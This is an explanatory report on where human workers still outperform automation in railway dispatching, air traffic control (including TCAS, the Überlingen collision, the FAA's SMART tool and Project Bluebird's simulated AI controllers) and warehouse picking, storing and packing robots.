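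In one case, a dispatcher called a driver to warn him that he was approaching an unexpected signal and should prepare to stop, because another train had stopped ahead. The signal alone should have been enough, but a driver who wasn't expecting it might have missed it or wondered whether it was faulty. The dispatcher called the warning a "courtesy". Track workers did dispatchers similar favours. Before asking for time on the track, they might call approaching trains to find out when they would pass, which saved the dispatcher from stopping to check. Dispatchers who knew a train was late sometimes offered a track crew the extra time.

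These workers also learned a lot from radio conversations that were not meant for them, because everyone on the radio could hear everyone else. A dispatcher who heard a conductor tell the driver "OK out of New London" could compare the time with the schedule and work out how late the train was. Dispatchers said they had sometimes overheard crews and realized they were working on the wrong track. Workers generally did not mention these habits in interviews, and the researchers found them mainly by watching people work. A designer who only asked staff what a new system needed to do could easily miss them.

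Replacing the radio with private digital messages would end this eavesdropping. The radio is noisy and crowded, and long instructions are easier to follow on a screen, so Roth and colleagues do not conclude that railways should keep it as it is. Digital messages can also go to several people at once, and a shared map could show every train and work crew, so that nobody has to work out their positions from overheard talk. But a sender has to decide who should receive a message, and a crew that doesn't know it is on the wrong track would not think to report it. A dispatcher who overhears the crew on the radio can catch the mistake.

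Positive Train Control, a US safety system, takes over a different part of the work. It can remind a driver about signals and speed limits and stop a train that is about to enter track without permission. Conductors had been giving those reminders and pulling the emergency brake if necessary. They also looked out for people on the track, helped inexperienced drivers, and kept drivers awake on long, dull journeys, none of which the system does. If its display faces only the driver, the conductor may also lose the information needed to check the driver's actions. But the system protects track workers when a crew makes a mistake or a message fails to get through. Roth and colleagues mostly predicted these effects from how people worked and what the technology was designed to do, and did not measure delays or accidents before and after its introduction.

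Controllers who share a room can communicate with a glance. AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design* summarizes a study of the London Underground by the sociologists Christian Heath and Paul Luff. In one episode, a controller was on the phone and not attending to a crisis on the railway line. A colleague looked rapidly back and forth between the display of train positions and a monitor, trying to alert the controller to the crisis without interrupting the call. Both people could see the displays, so the controller could tell what the colleague was looking at.

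A later paper, *Collaboration and control* (Heath and Luff, 1992), mentions the suggestion that some technologies fail because they take too little account of ordinary working practices. Its observations make that plausible by showing how staff keep one another informed while apparently doing separate jobs, but they do not show how much worse the service would run if staff stopped doing this. The Underground also automated other parts of its work very successfully despite these practices.

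### Why driverless metros are faster

Automation can work even where coordination is dense. The Victoria line has had automatic driving since 1968, with a member of staff in the cab. According to Bull's *State of the Art signalling still relies on people*, newer signalling later allowed it to run 36 trains an hour at peak times, or one every 100 seconds. Such a service has very little slack, and a delay to one train quickly affects those behind it.

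Paris Metro Line 1 opened in 1900 and has tight curves and stations only about 700 metres apart. Railway Gazette reports that after the line was converted to driverless operation between 2007 and 2012, its average speed rose from 24.4 to 30 kilometres an hour, an increase of 23%. This cut the time from one station to the next, including the stop, from about 103 seconds to 84.

Much of that saving comes from braking. Drivers who judge the stopping point by eye tend to brake early to avoid overshooting, while a computer can use a smaller margin. Trains on Line 1 also stop for a fixed 30 seconds. The operator fitted doors along the platform edge, which let trains enter stations at full speed because passengers can't lean over the track. Some of the improvement comes from these doors, but Railway Gazette attributes most of it to automation. Line 13, which has similar station spacing and also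 has platform doors and modern signalling, averages only 26 kilometres an hour.

Human drivers could probably close some of the gap if their employers wanted them to. A planner at New York City Transit told Railway Gazette that drivers there brake at about two-thirds of the maximum rate. They get into trouble for going too fast and triggering the safety system, but not for going too slowly. On New York's first line with computer-based train control, trains did not immediately run faster, but they kept to their timetable better than trains on other lines.

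Metros are much easier to automate because they are closed settings. Trains are usually alike, stop at every station, and enter or leave the line only at a depot. One organization runs the whole service. Bull describes plans for Toronto's Eglinton Crosstown line that varied the automation with the surroundings. Trains would run without staff in the depot and drive automatically in the tunnels, but people would drive them on the street, with a safety system as backup. The trains are the same in all three places, but on the street they share space with cars and pedestrians, whose movements the railway doesn't control.

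Most of the gain on Line 1 came from driving trains more precisely, which is a different job from deciding their order at a junction. Milan provides more direct evidence on deciding train order. *Optimal Real-Time Traffic Control in Metro Stations* (Mannino and Mascis, 2009) describes a program that controls train movements through metro stations, work that human dispatchers usually did. It has operated in Milan since July 2007. *Real-Time Traffic Control in Railway Systems* reports that the system could fully control the trains in Milan's terminal stations, but that few fully automated systems were then in use in Europe. Most ran only very simple lines and in practice supported human dispatchers.

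Main-line stations are harder to automate, but it can be done. A system for automatically directing trains went into service at Roma Tiburtina, a large station in Rome, and at Monfalcone in February 2014. According to *An Optimized, Automatic TMS In Operations In Roma Tiburtina And Monfalcone Stations*, it could find a good or optimal plan for real problems in less than a second. No person can compare as many possible train orders in that time. But how useful the plan is depends on whether the information behind it is correct.

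### Automating the main line in 2026

European railways are now testing whether automatic driving can bring some of the metro's precision to ordinary lines. In the main version, the train accelerates and brakes by itself while a driver stays in the cab, watches the track and takes over if something goes wrong. A more advanced version has no driver on board.

*Best practices report from mainline capacity assessment* (Aoun, Sehic and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of how much track capacity automatic driving could free. The simulations moved the trains in a timetable as close together as the rules allow, then calculated what share of each hour the trains occupied. On the busy Dutch corridor from Schiphol Airport through Amsterdam to Lelystad, automatic driving reduced that share by 6 to 12 percentage points. Ten points is six minutes in every hour, enough for at least one more train.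 On lines in southern Sweden, the reduction ranged from 1.2 to 10.7 points.

Most of the Dutch gain comes from assuming that automatic driving would let planners cut 15 seconds from the margin between trains. Planners normally leave a margin of 60 seconds between intercity trains and 45 between stopping trains, partly because drivers differ. The researchers based the 15-second cut on discussions with capacity experts at ProRail, which manages the Dutch network. With 24 trains an hour, it adds up to six minutes. The simulation therefore estimates the benefit of more consistent driving, but it can't establish that trains in mixed traffic will be consistent enough to achieve it.

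The project also tested software that predicts conflicts between trains and adjusts their timings. In one simulated case, a train stopped for four extra minutes at Amsterdam Zuid and would have blocked the train behind it for about eight seconds. The software gave the second train a new time to pass a point before the conflict. The second train slowed down earlier, avoided the conflict, and reached Schiphol one second ahead of schedule. A signaller would struggle to calculate such a small correction and pass it to a driver in time.

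In another case, a train running five minutes late was due to use the same platform track at Schiphol as the train behind it. Changing the second train's speed could not solve the problem, so the software reported it to the signaller, who moved the second train to the next track. The Dutch software could only adjust times. A computer can also choose a free track, and the Italian systems already directed trains through stations. In a real station, though, changing the track may also affect passengers waiting on the original platform and staff who have to meet the train.

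A separate Dutch experiment tested how people would work with self-driving trains. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes seven simulated days with 26 participants: seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers (who set routes) and six network controllers (who reroute or cancel trains over a wider area). Each team worked through a set of delays and then a more serious disruption, first with conventional trains and later with self-driving ones. Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

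| Situation | Staff | Conventional trains | Self-driving trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays | Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Delays | Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Disruption | Traffic controllers | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Disruption | Network controllers | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The increase was statistically significant for the delays but not for the disruption. Average trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5 over the day. The controllers did not consider the system acceptable for operational use.

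The controllers' main difficulty was that the software did not fit the way they divided the work. Dutch traffic controllers currently deal with a late train locally by changing when its route will be set, without changing the planned times. A self-driving train follows the planned times, so the network controllers had to change the plan itself. Automating the driver's work therefore created work in the control room. Dressler and colleagues suggest adapting either the software to Dutch roles or the roles to the software.

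This is good evidence that the prototype was badly integrated, but weaker evidence that automatic driving must increase controllers' workload. The version they used did not detect or resolve conflicts for them, although the software in the Schiphol tests could do some of that. Faults in the simulator may have added to the workload, and only five of the traffic controllers and none of the network controllers already knew the area. But every team worked with the self-driving trains second, in scenarios they had already seen, and participants said this made the work easier, so the true increase could have been larger. Technical problems also prevented any analysis of how well the trains ran, so the higher workload might have come with better or worse punctuality.

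The controllers also raised a problem that the simulation left out. They sometimes find mistakes in the official plan, such as a train scheduled to run at 100 kilometres an hour with carriages limited to 80, and bridges stay open for varying lengths of time. Experienced staff know to allow for both. Drivers also sometimes call to say they think they can make up a delay, and participants expected fewer of these calls once the trains drove themselves.

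## Where do air traffic controllers still outperform automation?

The Dutch rail controllers expected to lose the calls in which drivers offer to make up a delay. Air traffic controllers also rely on what they hear, and they have less time to act on it because an airliner can't stop and wait the way a train can at a red signal.

Controllers divide the sky into *sectors*, blocks of airspace that each have their own radio frequency. Two people usually work a busy sector side by side. One talks to the pilots, while the other plans ahead and agrees with controllers in neighbouring sectors how aircraft will cross the boundary. Controllers can change the sectors as traffic changes. The Paris en route centre handles flights between airports, and one half of its airspace has 11 sectors. Late at night, controllers can merge these until one position covers them all.

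To hand an aircraft over, the controllers of two sectors agree where it will cross the boundary, at what height and roughly when. The first controller then tells the pilot to change to the next frequency. Controllers normally have to keep each pair of aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two jets flying towards each other at 480 knots close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they cover five miles in about 19 seconds. A jet descending at 2,000 feet a minute takes 30 seconds to create 1,000 feet of separation. The controller therefore has to spot the conflict minutes ahead, and the solution may put one of the jets at a height that a third aircraft needs.

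### A storm and an emergency at once

An *edge case* is a situation that no one foresaw when writing the procedures or software. A storm combined with an emergency can be an edge case, though neither is one by itself because controllers train for each.

Suppose thunderstorms close the main route through a sector, and the controller turns eight aircraft south to avoid them. The controller of the southern sector was expecting two. Then one of the eight loses cabin pressure. Its pilot calls "Mayday" and starts descending through altitudes that other aircraft are using, towards 10,000 feet, where people can breathe without masks.

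| Fact | What reaches the computer | What passes by voice |
|---|---|---|
| Where each aircraft is | Position and height, every few seconds | Little |
| That there is an emergency | A special code, if the crew sets it | "Mayday" |
| What is wrong and what the crew can still do | Usually nothing | The pilot's account |
| Where the storm is passable | Radar images of the rain | Pilots' reports of turbulence, and turns they refuse |
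| The new heading of each aircraft | Only what the controller enters or the aircraft transmits | The instruction and the pilot's reply |
| How many extra aircraft the southern sector can take | A handover message, once the sectors agree | The phone call in which they agree |

A program that predicts conflicts from the original flight plans would project all eight aircraft through the storm. It would warn of conflicts that won't happen and could miss some that will. The controller has a better idea of where each aircraft is going, having just ordered the turns.

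But only one person can usefully speak on a frequency at a time, so eight crews asking for turns may block one another's calls. Eight aircraft also make 28 pairs, any of which could come into conflict while the controller is dealing with the emergency. A program with the right headings could check all 28 in an instant. The controller's advantage in this example comes mostly from having information that the computer lacks, and it shrinks as the computer receives more of that information. Many aircraft in Europe, for instance, now transmit the height and heading that the pilot has selected.

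### What controllers did with strips of paper

For decades, controllers tracked traffic with *flight progress strips*, slips of paper about 13 centimetres long that each carried the details of one flight. A printer typically produced the strip about 20 minutes before the aircraft arrived, and someone put it in a plastic holder and set it in a rack.

In the early 1990s, sociologists from Lancaster University watched British controllers at work to help computer scientists design an electronic display. In *From ethnographic record to system design*, Hughes, Randall and Shapiro (1992) discuss how to make such observations useful to designers. *Artifact as an Audit Trail*, a summary of the fieldwork, describes two controllers, two assistants and a sector chief who sat close enough to overhear one another. They kept a paper strip for each aircraft and wrote each change of plan on it, so it showed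 what they had altered as well as what was due to happen. According to *Public Artefact*, a companion summary, the team arranged the strips by the aircraft's height. Strips for aircraft about to enter the airspace went on the left and moved to the right as the aircraft crossed it, so a colleague could read the state of the sector from the rack.

The sociologists noticed that controllers found problems while sorting strips, a task the designers had at first expected to automate. To place a new strip, a controller had to compare it with the ones around it, and the strips for two aircraft due at the same point at the same height would be close together.

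Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* describes four months with a team of controllers in Paris, followed by a comparison of eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands. Controllers slid a paper flight strip out of line to mark a problem. A controller could put a strip at the edge of a colleague's view if it could wait, or directly in front of the colleague if it couldn't. Both could write on the strips while one of them talked to a pilot.

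Early electronic replacements for paper strips tended to lose these uses. Controllers had to type or click instead of scribbling two digits, and often each had a separate screen that a colleague couldn't reach across and rearrange. Mackay attributes the failure of many attempts to automate to controllers' attachment to the paper strip, and argues that researchers did not know enough to simply get rid of it.

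These studies explain what a replacement has to do, but they didn't measure how many delays or errors the paper strips prevented. Researchers working for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, removed the strips entirely in a simulator at the Atlanta centre. The controllers compensated, mainly by calling up flight plans on the computer more often, and the researchers found no clear loss of performance. Simulator sessions are shorter and more predictable than years of real traffic and weather, but the result counts against the idea that controllers can't work safely without paper.

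Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2004), in *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic*, made the first quantitative observations of how controllers used strips while handling live traffic. Controllers used strips similarly in many situations, although some uses varied with altitude, staffing and how the team cooperated. These counts can help designers decide which uses to preserve first.

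Paper also had a serious drawback. *Strip-TIC* points out that when a controller writes a new height on paper, the computer has no record of it. Any program that looks for conflicts then works from an outdated plan. *Strip-TIC* describes a French design that kept the paper but added a digital pen, cameras that tracked the strips, and projectors that displayed information on and around them. Controllers could keep writing on strips and sliding them while the computer recorded what they did.

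Most control centres took the simpler course of improving the screens. Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger (2020), in *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems*, report that digital strips have replaced paper in European centres that control lower airspace. Earlier researchers had expected this to change the work radically, but Huber and colleagues describe similarities as well as changes. The French civil aviation school, ENAC (2025), has trained controllers on systems without paper strips for nearly 15 years. The change came later in the United States, where the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, was still announcing the replacement of paper strips in control towers in April 2026 (Travel Tomorrow). Paper lasted a long time, and designers needed several attempts to replace it, but this doesn't show that electronic systems can't support controllers' informal coordination.

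### A conflict detector that is usually right

A digital record of controllers' instructions makes it easier for software to warn them of conflicts. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman published two experiments on how such warnings affect experienced controllers. The experiments simulated "free flight", a proposal to let pilots choose more of their own routes while controllers mostly monitored them. Controllers worked traffic with and without an aid that pointed out pairs of aircraft heading for a conflict.

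In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers detected conflicts better and had less mental workload with it. In the second, the aid failed to point out one conflict, and more controllers missed that conflict with the aid than without it. Eye-tracking suggested a reason, since the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less often when they had the aid, while those who caught it had not.

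It is tempting to conclude that an imperfect aid is worse than none, but the second experiment's main result concerns a conflict on which the aid had already failed. What matters over a whole year is how often that happens. Let r be the share of conflicts that the aid points out, and suppose controllers deal with all of those. Let m be the share they would find by themselves if they had no aid, and s the share they find when they have an aid but it stays silent. They do better with the aid when:

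r + (1 − r)s > m

Suppose controllers find 95% of conflicts when working alone but, when working with an aid, find only 60% of the conflicts it misses. An aid that catches 99% of conflicts then raises the total found from 95% to 99.6%, while one that catches 80% lowers it to 92%. With these invented numbers, an aid improves detection only if it catches more than 87.5% of conflicts.

In practice the three quantities affect one another. People may check less when the aid is more reliable, so s can fall as r rises, even if they lose no skill over the years. The conflicts the aid misses may also be the hardest for a person to spot. And an aid can be reliable in normal traffic but poor in a storm, if pilots are turning away from their planned routes and nobody has time to enter the changes. Its average score could then be high even though it performs poorly when controllers have the least time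 to make up for it.

### When pilots should obey the machine

In the last half-minute before a possible collision, automation coordinates aircraft better than controllers do. Most airliners carry the *traffic collision avoidance system* (TCAS), which works independently of the controller. It queries nearby aircraft by radio about once a second. Their transponders reply automatically with their height, and TCAS works out their distance from how long the reply takes. It then estimates the time until the aircraft meet, which is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. For example, two aircraft ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots would meet in 40 seconds.

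TCAS first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it tells them to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have TCAS, their units exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

Each side must adjust to the other with almost no slack, but machines do this well because designers reduced it to a small, formal problem. The units only have to take a few measurements and choose between up and down. A controller would have to notice the conflict, choose a solution, and wait for a free moment on the radio and then for the pilot to respond.

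On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and was also guiding a late arrival to another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen and the main telephone system. Controllers in Karlsruhe received an automatic warning about the two jets and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

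The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew complied. A crew member on the Tupolev pointed out the instruction to climb, but the crew kept following the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions and told them again to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

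Either plan would probably have worked if everyone had followed it. The aircraft would have separated if the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS instructed, or if the 757 had stayed level while the Tupolev descended beneath it on the controller's order. The danger came from mixing the two plans, because the controller gave the order to one crew by voice and neither TCAS unit received notice that the crew was going to follow it.

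German investigators blamed the late detection of the conflict and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending. They also faulted the Swiss company for tolerating a single controller at night, and the TCAS rules for being incomplete and partly contradictory. The previous year, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's mistaken order to descend against a TCAS instruction to climb. International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. Once pilots report doing so, the controller must stop trying to change their path.

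This clear rule for pilots covers a narrow situation and doesn't justify trusting machines over controllers in general. TCAS can't coordinate with an aircraft that has no working transponder. Close to the ground, it stops issuing instructions to climb or descend because following them could be dangerous. In January 2025, a passenger jet and a military helicopter collided that close to the ground near Washington, killing 67 people.

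### The FAA's AI planning tool

The FAA's newest AI system works hours or days before a flight, and TCAS works seconds before a possible collision, so controllers still handle the minutes in between.

The system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), began limited use around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. It is part of a 12-year, $875 million contract with the company Air Space Intelligence, and reports often give that full sum as SMART's price. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the contract also pays for a new data system that will be the backbone of the FAA's national command centre.

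The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* explains that airlines and the agency often plan from different data and on different timelines, so they may not discover a clash between their plans until aircraft are at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. SMART is meant to address this by combining about 200 streams of data, including weather, routes, traffic and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. These predictions could give planners some of the common ground they now lack.

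Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, explains that FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send SMART's recommendations to the command centre in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities that run the affected airspace. Local managers then decide whether to act on them, and controllers still keep the aircraft apart. In terms of the four functions described earlier, SMART gathers information, analyses it and proposes a decision, but people make the decision and carry it out.

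Alaska Airlines already uses software from the same company in a similar way. Its dispatchers use a tool called Flyways AI to compare possible routes and then pick one, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). SMART, however, has to serve many airlines and control centres at once, and they may not agree on which flights should give way.

Duffy has said "hell no" to having AI replace controllers and manage the airspace. The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool* reported that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Reuters better tools would lead to much better decisions. Nick Daniels, the controllers' union leader, has described SMART as a tool for planning ahead, not for separating aircraft.

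More than two dozen lawmakers asked the government to suspend SMART in a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They complained that they had seen no safety evaluation and that some front-line staff had learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. They also worried that overworked controllers would rely too heavily on automated recommendations. They asked whether controllers could override a recommendation after their local managers had accepted it, and whether anyone would record the override. Without such a record, the FAA could not easily learn about edge cases that its staff recognized and SMART missed.

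The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it more widely. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the agency extended it to the airspace of all 22 American en route centres. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports the first results. With SMART's help, planners had moved 180 flights to new routes. On average, this saved each flight 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel.

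That is 30 hours of flying time, from fewer than four reroutings a day. The result is encouraging but provides little evidence of how much SMART added, because FAA planners rerouted flights before they had it and might have moved some of the 180 anyway. The average also covers only the rerouted flights. As with the Bangkok roads, a fair measure would include any added delay for other traffic on their new routes and any reduced delay on their old ones.

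On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, noting that it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 24 House Democrats wrote again on 24 November. They requested proof that the FAA had validated SMART before the expansion and asked what would keep traffic moving if the software failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. Because SMART is separate from live control, a fault in it is less likely to endanger an aircraft directly, but managers could still overload a sector by accepting a bad recommendation.

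### AI controllers in simulation

Researchers in Britain are trying to automate the controllers' job. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider. The project has built a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of UK airspace, in which AI agents can practise giving instructions to aircraft.

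*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator that can replay recorded traffic up to the edge of a chosen sector. Once an aircraft comes under the agent's control, the simulator takes over its movement and allows for uncertainty about how it will fly. The agent uses instructions common at the London control centre, such as telling an aircraft to fly direct to a certain point or to contact the next sector, and a simple simulated pilot responds. Human controllers can use the same simulation, so researchers could give a person and an agent identical traffic.

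The project assesses its agents with a framework inspired by the basic course that NATS trainees take. This is more useful than comparing the agents with another program, because instructors already use the course to judge people. The course is a demanding test of elementary skills, but a trainee who passes still has to learn a particular sector and handle its live traffic under supervision before working alone.

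The twin does represent the formal parts of coordination between sectors. It records agreed crossing points, heights and handover times, and lets users change them. In the storm example, an agent could use this format to offer the southern sector an aircraft at a different height. It would need another channel to learn that the pilot was struggling with the controls, or that the neighbouring controller could take two more aircraft but not six.

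Bluebird's partners also plan trials in which several agents control adjoining sectors, and what they call the world's first live "shadow" trial of a sector. In a shadow trial, an agent receives live traffic data and chooses instructions, but the aircraft follow only the human controller. This would test the agent on real weather and unexpected events without risking a collision, but it can't fully show how well the agent would have done. If the agent would have turned an aircraft that the controller left alone, the live data won't show what would have happened after the turn, and no neighbouring controller will have had to agree to it.

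## Where do people still outperform automation in warehouses?

Warehouse operators have less need for shadow trials, because a robot that drops a parcel rarely hurts anyone. They can let robots handle real orders on the same floor as people doing the same job and compare the two directly.

Suppose a customer orders a paperback and a soft toy. Workers or machines have already unloaded both from a lorry and stored them. Now they have to bring the items out of storage, pick them from among other goods, and pack them. Someone also has to deal with *exceptions*, such as a toy that has fallen on the floor.

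People may do better than robots at these steps because the steps require manipulation or coordination. *Manipulation* is gripping and moving things, such as pulling a squashed toy out from under a saucepan. Coordination matters when robots block an aisle, the paperback is missing from its shelf, a rush order has to go ahead of others, or one worker needs help from another. If a person would still do better at the same task in an otherwise empty warehouse, the advantage comes from hands, eyes or individual judgement. The advantage supports the claim about coordination only if it would disappear there.

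| Step | Who is faster | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading boxes | Robots, according to one operator | Boxes are easy to grip |
| Storing mixed items | People, slightly | People are better at making room in a crowded bin |
| Travel | Robots | They bring the shelves to people, who no longer have to walk |
| Picking mixed items | People for the hardest requests; Amazon claims similar speeds for most others | Other goods hide or trap the item |
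| Packing | No direct comparison | Robots still fumble soft or awkward items |
| Exceptions | Mostly people | Robots often can't fix their own mistakes |

### Storing the paperback and the toy

Robots already seem good at unloading. Futurism's *Unfulfillment Center* reports that Sally Miller, chief information officer of the shipping company DHL, said a robot called Stretch unloads about twice as many boxes an hour as people do. That is a satisfied customer's estimate, and she did not say what the robot cost.

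Storing single items is harder. Amazon keeps them in *pods*, fabric bookcases about 2.5 metres tall. Each pod has many bins that hold a mixture of products behind elastic bands. Staff put items into these bins by hand more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that does the same job.

A person first checks each item for damage and removes those the robot can't take, such as liquids. A conveyor carries the rest to a wall of 32 slots beside the robot. Cameras photograph the pod. Software then estimates how much room the robot could make in each bin and matches an item to a space. One machine pulls the elastic bands aside. A robot arm pushes the bin's contents together with a thin metal plank, then feeds in the new item on small conveyor belts built into its gripper.

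In March 2025, people stored an average of 243 items an hour, and robots on the same floor stored 224, about 8% fewer. The comparison slightly flatters the robots, because a person had already removed unsuitable items. But one person can feed three robot cells, which at that rate would store 672 items an hour between them. (This leaves out the people who repair the robots and pick up what they drop.)

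The robots were also still improving. For each possible attempt, newer software predicts the chance of success, p, and uses it to calculate the expected number of items stored per unit of time:

p(N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p)N/(T + t₀)

Here N is the number of items stored so far, T is the time spent so far, and t₁ and t₀ are the times the attempt will take if it succeeds or fails. The software prioritises the attempts that raise this rate the most, so it makes riskier attempts when the robot has been working slowly. In a separate test at one cell, the software raised the rate from 308 to 326 items an hour. The same 6% gain would have raised the March average to about 237, almost level with people.

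Observers checked 100,000 attempts and found that the robots stored the item correctly in 86% of them. In another 9%, the robot kept hold of the item and sent it back for another try. Most of the remaining 5% involved dropped items, and only 0.24% of attempts damaged anything. Soft toys and books caused trouble. One toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, bent downwards and slid out, and the pages of a book folded back when they hit the item beside it. Hudson and colleagues compared the robots' speed with people's but not their error rates, so it is unclear whether robots or people drop more items.

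The robots were much slower when they had to push other items aside to make room. When they used existing space, 91% of attempts succeeded and the average attempt, counting failures, took 11.3 seconds, or 12.4 seconds per item stored. When they had to make room first, 67% of attempts succeeded and the average rose to 15.4 seconds, or 23.1 seconds per item stored.

A person can hold back the bands and shift the contents with one hand while sliding the new item in with the other. Hudson and colleagues still consider people faster at this part of the job. This advantage comes from manipulation, since people would keep it even in an empty warehouse. People are slower with large items, low bins and the top rows, which they need a step ladder to reach. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, people's average rate would rise by 4.5%.

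### Travel is dense coordination, and software does it well

In older warehouses, people walk from shelf to shelf. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, low wheeled robots drive under shelving units called pods, lift them and carry them to people at workstations. Allgor, Cezik and Chen (2023) report in *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* that early robotic warehouses were more efficient overall than those without robots.

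This work requires a lot of coordination. Different people may pick the paperback and the toy from different pods, and the first item to arrive waits on a shelf in a wall of part-finished orders. If the wall fills up, picking is delayed, which Allgor and colleagues call "gridlock". Each choice of pod therefore affects what other workers can pick next. The software also has to meet deadlines, keep pickers in every zone busy and avoid sending the packers more than they can handle.

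The software plans tens of minutes of work, carries out only the first minute, and then plans again with the latest orders. A rush order can go ahead of others without anyone asking a favour, because the software has a record of the orders and what each pod holds.

Amazon's original algorithm chose the most urgent items first, then looked for efficient ways to collect them. A 2015 redesign cut the distance robots travelled per item by 62% and the number of robots needed by 31%. These figures compare two algorithms, so they don't measure the advantage over human planners, but a person could hardly replan a whole warehouse every minute. As on driverless metros, automation in a closed setting can handle coordination that is dense but formal.

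### Picking one item from a crowded bin

Picking a paperback is harder for a robot than storing one. A storing robot can choose among 32 items and up to 52 bins, and leave an awkward combination for later. A picking robot has to find the paperback the customer ordered, which may be behind or underneath something else.

In *Vulcan Pick*, Park, Kulick and colleagues describe Amazon's robot for picking items from storage bins. The robot pulls items out sideways, which can drag neighbouring items along. Items can also drop suddenly once the bin no longer supports them, so a small conveyor rises to just below the bin to catch them. Before a pod of bins reaches the robot, software examines photographs of each bin and sends the difficult requests to people.

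The system can take up to 80% of requests, and it had a success rate of more than 90% in a six-month trial. If it takes 80 of every 100 requests and succeeds with 90% of those, people still have to handle 28. The trial covered just over 12,000 customer orders, or about 65 a day, so it is weak evidence of how the robot would perform at full scale. Amazon's *Introducing Vulcan* reports that its Vulcan robots can handle about three quarters of products and move stock at speeds comparable to people's. The speed comparison is Amazon's claim about its own product, whereas the storage study gives separate rates for people and robots.

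Robots can work much faster when every item is the same. In *Pickalo* (2026), a robot picked from a bin of about 350 copies of one known object. Over 30 half-hour runs, its median rate was 600 picks an hour, with 97% succeeding.

| Robot | Task | Range of items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's storing robot | Putting items into shared bins | Designed for 80% of items | 224 an hour, compared with 243 for people; 86% of attempts succeeded |
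| Vulcan Pick | Taking a requested item out of a shared bin | Up to 80% of requests | More than 90% succeeded |
| Pickalo | Emptying a bin | One known object | 600 an hour; 97% succeeded |

These success rates measure different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the robots, but they do show how much the variety of items matters. The goods in the Pickalo task were easier to handle than those in the Amazon tasks. The Pickalo task required no less coordination with other people, since all three robots mostly worked alone.

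Robots are also getting better at handling varied objects. At a 2017 contest that Amazon organized, the winning robot succeeded in 72% of its grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt, with only 32 items in the container. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) describes a newer system that sorted boxes of 10 to 15 randomly arranged objects. It finished all ten trials without human help, while the three competing systems needed help in every trial. Ten trials are too few to establish a reliable error rate, but people may soon lose any advantage that depends on robots' clumsiness.

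### The packers who chose a bigger box

Packing raises its own manipulation problems. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), a robot learned to put small bags into boxes that already held a product. It sometimes grabbed several bags and dropped one, or left a bag sticking out. One cause was its wrist camera's poor view of where the bag should go.

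Software has already taken over another part of packing, the choice of box. Warehouses run by the Chinese company Alibaba use an algorithm that tells workers which box to use and how to arrange the items to waste as little space as possible. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for about 5.8% of packages, usually by switching to a larger box, which took extra time and used more cardboard.

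Some workers departed from the instructions because they had information the algorithm lacked and had a better solution. They might notice, for example, that a coat folds smaller than its listed size. Others could not or did not want to follow the plan exactly, perhaps because it meant fitting six items together like a puzzle. Only the first kind of departure is evidence of better human judgement, because the second shows just that the plan was hard to carry out.

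The researchers trained a program to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm for two weeks in 2018, in an experiment with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the packages the program had singled out, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%, according to the published abstract of *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*. (Another summary by Van Mieghem and colleagues gives 30.1% and 24.5%, almost the same drop.)

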